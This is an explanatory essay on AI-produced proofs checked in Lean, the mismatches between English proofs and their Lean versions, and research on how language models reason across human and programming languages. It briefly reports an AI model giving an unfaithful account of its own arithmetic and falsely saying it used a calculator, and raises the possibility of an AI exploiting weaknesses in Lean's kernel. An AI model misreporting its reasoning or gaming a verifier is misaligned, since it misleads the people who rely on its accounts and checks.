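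Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in one of the independent checks, all 175,187 files compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind those theorems. Torres reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis. This greatly reduced the usual worry about mistranslation, because Alpöge and Claude hadn't written the statement themselves.

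Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide to the proof, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, whose proofs still have to be written up. So far, the only complete public version of the argument is in Lean, and Tao ranks it last of three results by how well people understand them.

### Sharing lemmas between agents

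Lean could help a large search even if no single model reasons better in it. At the Olympiad, Seed-Prover could safely build on thousands of its own proved facts because Lean had checked each one. A group of agents could share lemmas in the same way, since once Lean has accepted a proof, the other agents need to read only the statement. In English, each agent has to reread another's proof or trust it, and one false lemma could spoil the work of a hundred agents.

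Errors had many chances to spread in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to others. It also gave the agents the Euler proof that nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. A mistake in that proof could have misled thousands of agents. OpenAI doesn't report checking the proof in Lean first, or sharing any Lean-checked lemmas during the search, which still succeeded.

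The clearest example of agents sharing Lean lemmas is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem by a team of Claude agents in August. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a platform on which agents posted theorem statements in a shared graph. An agent could plan around a statement while another agent was still proving it. After eleven days, the finished graph had 29,511 theorems. People wrote no mathematics for it beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

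Lean alone did not keep errors from spreading there. Agents can't prove a false statement, but they may waste days trying to, or making plans that depend on it. So other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. In the published excerpts, they did this in English and mathematical notation. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out that another had wrongly assumed certain series had coefficients with bounded denominators. The second agent checked the point and dropped its planned route, noting that the theorem it wanted might still be true.

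The agents could use Lean to check which results were safe to use, but they had to judge for themselves which were worth pursuing and whether a plan was realistic. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma marked as a few days' work needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project rated at months of work.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code and concluded that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*. That is fair if the question is whether Lean helps discover theorems, since the agents followed a known argument. The same platform might work for a new proof, and one as large as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems a natural candidate. But no published account of the autumn discoveries clearly shows agents building on one another's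 Lean-checked lemmas.

### Retractions with and without certificates

On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. We would expect this if Lean catches mistakes that models and their developers miss.

The numbers are too small to measure the effect. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals from OpenAI's October release in its first four days. If certificates made no difference, the chance that all three would come from the 58% without one is 0.58³, or about 20%. (Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.)

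A false result can't get a certificate unless the statement or the checker is faulty, so errors are concentrated among the results without one. This is a benefit of checking, but developers may also find it easier to formalize their more reliable results. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

The clean record may partly reflect how little anyone has checked the statements, since a Lean proof of the wrong statement won't be retracted until somebody notices the difference. Four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean theorems matched the problems OpenAI said it had solved. According to Torres, Buzzard noted in mid-November that many of the results still hadn't gone through the standard tests.

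Lean itself can also have bugs. Aaronson recalls kernel bugs that once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses, though he sees no sign of this in the Riemann proof. Several separately written checkers accepted that proof, so a bug would have to affect all of them to let a false proof through.

### A correct Lean proof of a badly proved theorem

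An English proof remains unverified even when the formal statement is faithful and the kernel is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise this objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, where they distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization.

In the first task, somebody has already translated the theorem correctly into Lean, and the AI writes a Lean proof using an English proof as a guide. It succeeds if Lean accepts the proof with no gaps or extra axioms. In the second, the AI must faithfully translate a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments. Only the second task can be used to verify the text, but developers usually test the first.

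The simplest example from Bastounis and colleagues is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A bad English proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is valid, but the English proof is still wrong.

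They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean files. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of a given function F, and the closest Lean theorem is weaker. To control m derivatives of the solution, the lemma requires m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean theorem requires m + 5. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each pair k of whole numbers. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is enough for a finite total because the number of pairs at distance about r from zero grows only in proportion to r. In the Lean proof, they shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the extra derivative.

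The second mismatch is larger. At one point the paper bounds the effect of pressure by citing a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler property of the operator and an inequality involving the derivative of the velocity, and it arrives at a different bound. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment. The Lean proof may differ here because nobody had formalized the published theorem.

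Bastounis and colleagues argue that readers should give OpenAI's English proof the same scrutiny as any other new proof. They do not claim that it is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true.

### What the undecidability result rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials and selects one, p. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if no such n exists, r is undefined and there is nothing to translate.

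A faithful translator therefore has to know whether n exists. No program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in natural numbers. Deciding whether some value of n leaves the equation without a solution, as the translator must, is harder still. With nine or more unknowns, no program could always do it, even if it were told whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem). A stronger version of the result shows that resolving such ambiguities in general is beyond every level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems.

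Lean's acceptance doesn't help here. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so the textbook's n doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity without warning.

The theorem is correct, but it only applies to a translator that must handle every possible text. A cautious translator could translate only when given a proof that n exists. It would reject some meaningful sentences, but it wouldn't have to mistranslate any. Human translators have no known way to avoid the limit either.

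Undecidability also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. When asked about the relevant passages, GPT-6 Astra identified each discrepancy in under four minutes, and Bastounis and colleagues compare the arguments in detail. The more practical problem is that current systems accept any Lean proof that compiles, so a model doesn't have to follow the English closely. Models are also unreliable at judging whether a Lean translation is faithful to the original. In 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the accuracy checks. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but a member of the Lean community examined it and concluded that none of them had been formalized accurately.

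*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) later extended the objection. It treats the mismatch in the number of derivatives as detectable by comparing the two statements. Comparing the arguments is much harder, because it means comparing the structure of the proofs. OpenAI's September account came out before the objection and doesn't address it. The simplest defence is that nobody needs the English proof to know that the theorem is true, and Bastounis and colleagues already grant this.

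### The Lean text as an argument of its own

If the Lean proof departs from the English one, then during the 17 hours of formalization that followed OpenAI's 88-hour search, GPT-6 Astra had to find at least some valid steps that the paper didn't contain. If a reader later found a serious mistake in the paper, the Lean proof would still establish the theorem, and part of the credit for proving it would shift from the search to the formalization.

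This is some of the best evidence from the autumn that a model can do new mathematics while producing Lean. But the steps were local repairs or detours within an argument that other agents had already found. They also didn't require Lean's notation. Bastounis and colleagues write out the Lean version of the pressure argument in about a page of ordinary mathematical language. GPT-6 Astra may have worked it out in English before writing the code.

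The Riemann proof avoids this kind of mismatch because, as Torres points out, there is no published English argument to compare with the Lean proof. Any readable account that follows, such as Rubinstein's guide, could differ from the Lean proof or contain its own mistakes, and the original certificate wouldn't cover it.

### The unit distance disproof, in English first

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the disproof emerged while the company was evaluating an unreleased model.

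Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recounts that Buzzard first asked whether the counterexample had a Lean proof, and was told it did not. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the argument. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge judged that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. This case shows that a model can produce a research-level result, and that mathematicians can accept it, without a formal proof. The model may have run programs, so the case doesn't show that English reasoning alone was enough.

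People could also improve on the argument because they could read it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially strengthened the result within weeks. In the Riemann case, people are still trying to extract an argument they can follow.

Readable proofs become harder to check as they get longer. On the day of the Riemann release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

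## Evidence from inside models and from other human languages

The files published with a research-level proof can't show whether a model worked out a step in English before writing it in Lean. To see how much the written language matters, researchers have compared the internal states that different languages produce, mostly in small models. They have also varied the human language used in the chain of thought. If a model solves different problems in English and in Chinese, the language must affect the reasoning and not just record it.

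### Concepts that several languages share

As a transformer processes a token, each layer revises a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model uses this vector to score every token in its vocabulary. A method called the logit lens does the scoring early, with the vector h from a middle layer:

p = softmax(O·h).

Here O is the matrix the model normally uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows which token would be most probable if the model stopped at that layer.

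Early results with this method suggested that models think in English. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3. After layer 17 of 32, and until about layer 31, the vector was closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. But the pattern depended on the training data. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, passed through states closer to Chinese when given English text. BLOOM, a more evenly multilingual model, had no dominant language in its middle layers, though its vectors for a sentence and its translation were still similar.

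The logit lens can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a vector close to an English word may represent a concept for which that word is only the nearest label.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether the shared states need English at all. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and another model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They then broke the models' activity into features, which are patterns that a second network learns to pick out and that often match a recognizable concept. They scored each feature by

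H = −Σ p(l)·log p(l),

where p(l) is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. After rescaling, H is 0 for a feature that responds to one language and 1 for one that responds equally to all five. A feature that two of the five languages share equally would score 0.43. The average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, even in the model that had never seen English. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that even models that each learn a single language end up with similarly structured representations.

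Anthropic's researchers examined a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work published on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the computation they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 strongly influenced the answer in all three. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, because changing the shared features changed the answer. However, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, and they found that English still had a special role as the default output.

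The overlap may be greater in long chains of thought than in single sentences. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the last sentences shared more features than the first. For unrelated sentences, the last shared fewer features than the first, so longer context alone doesn't explain the increase within paragraphs.

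These experiments concern single words and short passages. Two chains of thought can use the same concepts and still take different steps, so shared features don't show that a model would find the same proof in both languages.

### English words on the way to Python

Wu and colleagues found similar states for code. They applied the logit lens to Llama-2 at 6,923 commas in Python lists such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`. In the middle layers, the vector was closer to the English word "and" than to the token that came next.

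Researchers also changed the code Llama-2 wrote by adding vectors for English words to its internal state. Python's `range` function can take just an end point, or a start and an end. For 159 calls that had only an end point, they subtracted the vector for "end" from the vector for "start" and added the result to a middle layer. When they scaled up the added vector enough, Llama-2 wrote `range(0, end)` in up to 67% of cases.

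*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies two Llama models as they translate programs between seven programming languages. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, its middle layers favoured words such as "range" and "until", although the Rust code expresses the same idea with two dots. English words ranked above the keywords of any programming language in the middle layers, but a list of English words is far longer than a list of Python keywords, so it has more chances to match.

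The sharing is also incomplete. Kargaran and colleagues found neurons specialized for English that they could switch off with little effect on how well the models predicted code. For C#, they struggled to find neurons they could switch off without affecting other programming languages.

What a model writes may not match what it computes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum as roughly 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. One feature used in this sum, for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, also helped the model predict the year in a journal citation, because volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995. The model explained the sum only after answering, so the mismatch doesn't show that a chain of thought is equally unreliable. Anthropic traced one chain of thought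 in which the model did calculate the square root it wrote about, and another in which it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and was apparently guessing.

### Reasoning in the language of the question

Models often reason in English even when the question is in another language. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, tested whether this helps, using 250 school word problems in English and 13 other languages, and 198 graduate-level science questions translated into Danish and five Indian languages. They told open models which language to reason in and started the models' reasoning with a phrase in that language.

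Reasoning in English generally gave more correct answers. On the school problems, its advantage was larger for languages with less training text, such as Swahili and Telugu. The advantage was larger on the science questions than on the school problems, except in Danish. GPT-4o-mini also counted more instances of checking and backtracking in the English reasoning.

Part of the gap may come from how models split words into tokens. Harrasse and colleagues found that much of the processing in their models' first layers went into putting Arabic words back together from fragments. Saji and colleagues limited answers to 10,000 tokens on the school problems and 30,000 on the science questions, which left less room for reasoning in languages whose words take more tokens.

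Reasoning in English can also fail when the model misunderstands the question. In one Hindi problem, a man writes two five-page letters a week to each of three people, at six minutes a page, which takes him three hours. When the model reasoned in English, it misread this as two letters in total and answered two hours. It got the right answer when it reasoned in Hindi.

Saji and colleagues blame such mistranslations for 77% of the wrong answers on school problems in languages with little training text, and for 30% in languages with plenty. GPT-4o-mini made these judgments and agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. It checked only whether each wrong answer involved a translation error, so the tested model might also have failed in the original language. Still, such an error has the same effect as a mistranslated Lean statement.

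### Models that mix languages

Some models switch languages in the middle of a chain of thought. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched at least once on 77.4% of mathematics problems posed in Chinese but on only 0.6% of the same problems in English. Many switches were to English technical terms such as "undefined", which takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous.

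To test whether mixing languages helped, Li and colleagues blocked every English word token while the model answered in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, or 28 of its 500 problems, but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The drop on MATH500 may come partly from the restriction itself, since blocking a model's preferred tokens may do harm in any language.

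A small network that predicted whether each language switch would help, and allowed or blocked it accordingly, raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined more than 80,000 chains of thought. Mostly English reasoning and accurate switches were associated with right answers, while very frequent switching was associated with wrong ones. These correlations don't show that frequent switching causes errors, because models also mix languages more on harder problems, where they would make more mistakes anyway (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*).

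Wang and colleagues also restricted which script models could reason in. On logic puzzles in Hindi, allowing only the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%. Reasoning in the native script gave the lowest scores for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. Using the logit lens, they found that the mix of scripts inside the models closely matched the mix in the written reasoning, so the switching between scripts reflects a tendency already present in the internal states.

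| Change | Test | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running code instead of simulating it | Tong and colleagues, algorithmic tasks | From 17.4% to 48.8%, a relative gain of about 180% |
| Reasoning in Latin script | Wang and colleagues, Hindi puzzles | Relative gain of 44–115% |
| Chinese only instead of free mixing | Li and colleagues, MATH500 | Loss of 5.6 points |

The models and tasks differ, so only the rough sizes of the effects can be compared. Switching a model out of a language it knows poorly can help a great deal, though less than execution did in Tong and colleagues' tests. When the model knows both languages well, switching makes a difference of only a few points. Unequal training could explain this pattern even if the languages suit reasoning equally well.

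Programs can also help where a model's command of the question's language is weak. *When natural language is not enough* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025) found that written chains of thought were more accurate in languages with plenty of training text, while program-aided prompting also brought significant gains in languages with little. An interpreter does the calculation in that method, so the result doesn't show that Python is easier to reason in than Swahili.

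Reinforcement learning can also change how often models use English or code. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math models that initially answered sometimes in prose and sometimes with Python. During training they switched almost entirely to prose. Their scores rose on AIME and MATH500, where prose was more accurate before training, but fell on Minerva, where Python was more accurate.

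### Reasoning without words

In a chain of thought, the model takes each token it generates back in as input, but that input doesn't have to be words. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers.

In 2024 Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that feeds a model's internal vector straight back into it for several steps, without turning it into a word, before the model writes an answer. They trained GPT-2, a small, old model. On logic puzzles that required planning, it scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with a written chain of thought. On school word problems, it scored 34.1% with Coconut and 42.9% with a written chain of thought. So words weren't necessary for some kinds of multi-step reasoning, though they helped with others. These results come from one small model and are weak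 evidence of how the method would affect a current one.

An interpreter can't run a vector and Lean can't check one, so a model that passes vectors forward also loses what made formal languages so useful in the earlier experiments. It would still have to write out a program or proof to use these tools. People can't read the vector steps either.

Ordinary reasoning models also do some of their reasoning before they write it down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found signs of a correct answer early in the reasoning, especially in languages with plenty of training text. The internal process was similar across languages and tended to follow the one for English. Some of these answers were memorized, so an early correct answer doesn't always indicate hidden reasoning.

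### Code in the training data

Even a model that reasons only in English has usually learned from code. Kargaran and colleagues note that developers commonly include code in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even for models not designed for programming. In 2024 Aryabumi and colleagues compared models pretrained with and without code. Adding code improved natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50% to about 54%.

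To find out which part of code helps, Waheed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programs with either damaged structure or damaged meaning. Damaging the structure did more harm, particularly on mathematics and programming tasks. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and even programs with misleading comments remained useful. This suggests that regular structure matters more than correct content or the exact grammar of a programming language. But fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so the explanation may not apply to pretraining.

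The effect of the amount of code is harder to study because, with a fixed training budget, adding code means removing other text. A gain could come from the added code or from the removal of poor prose.

### Lean with unfamiliar names

Lean proofs still contain English, despite the language's strict grammar. Lean's library is full of names such as `add_comm`, short for the commutativity of addition, and a model may rely on these names as well as on the logic. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this by scrambling the names in the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up the basic facts of arithmetic from a few axioms.

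The theorem that 0 + n = n might look like this before and after scrambling:

```lean
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n
theorem w9k_e (n : Rq7t) : pzx vu3 n = n
```

Both have the same proof by induction. Li gave five models 68 such theorems, with all the earlier definitions and results in the prompt. At noise level λ, each character in a name had a λ^2.5 chance of being replaced, so λ = 0.4 replaced about 10% of characters and λ = 1 replaced them all. The method also inserted and deleted some characters. Each model made five attempts per theorem at each of six noise levels.

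GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems as the names changed. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Li classes as reasoning models, showed no significant loss. A real loss could have gone undetected, because the test has only 68 theorems. GPT-5's p-value was 0.09, not far from the usual cutoff of 0.05.

All five models took longer with scrambled names. Li suggests that they had to reconstruct the logic without familiar cues, but random strings also tend to take more tokens to read and write. The models may still have recognized ordinary arithmetic from its structure, although none of their outputs mentioned this. Li asked for a plan in ordinary language before each proof, so even with meaningless names this wasn't a test of reasoning in Lean alone.

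### The same theorem in different words

Superficial details other than names also affect Lean provers. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote 488 competition problems in 5 to 15 equivalent ways each, for example by changing the order of the assumptions or rearranging an equation. They confirmed in Lean that the versions were equivalent.

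With eight attempts on the validation problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 78.4% of the original statements and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewrites. On the test problems, its success rate fell only from 61.7% to 59.7%. The larger drop on the validation problems, which developers often use when choosing between models, suggests that some of the prover's success there depended on familiar wording.

Rewording could change the success rate on individual theorems much more than the average. In some cases the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. Dividing the attempts among several versions can therefore help. Suppose a prover succeeds half the time on one version and never on another. Eight attempts at a version chosen at random will produce a proof about 50% of the time, while four attempts at each will produce one 94% of the time. On a set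 of altered inequality problems, this approach raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 37.3% to 45.5% with the same 64 attempts. Olejniczak and colleagues mainly tested provers that don't reason at length before writing a proof, and those that do may be less sensitive to wording.

### A channel for thought or a tool

One view is that the model computes with concepts that English, Chinese and Python share, and the text only carries results from one step to the next. The experiments that change French or Chinese answers by using English features support this view, as does the near-zero average effect of switching from English to code that is never run. Coconut's success on logic puzzles suggests that the results need not be carried in words at all. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) states the strong form of this view in its title. On this view, a model reasons badly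 in Hindi because it has seen too little Hindi, and enough training would close the gap.

The other view is that language is a tool that makes some steps easier than others. For example, multiplying by ten is trivial in ordinary numerals and awkward in Roman ones, although both describe the same numbers. A model's chain of thought is also its working memory, so the way it writes one step affects what it can easily do next. The rewritten Lean theorems are the best evidence for this, because the rewriting changed their form but not their logic or language.

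The two views can be reconciled. If a change of notation makes ten problems easier and ten others harder, the average score stays the same, but a system that tries both notations will solve more problems. That would also fit the earlier finding that a vote over programs in five languages beat a vote over five Python programs.

The two views make different predictions about a model that is equally fluent in two languages. If language is only a channel, the model should find the same problems easy in both. If it is a tool, some problems should be reliably easier in one of them. QwQ-32B-Preview comes close to equal fluency, since its overall accuracy on MATH500 was about the same for Chinese and English prompts. But it could have solved different problems in each language, and it often switched to English when answering in Chinese. A proper test would restrict the model to one language at a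 time and have it attempt every problem many times in each.
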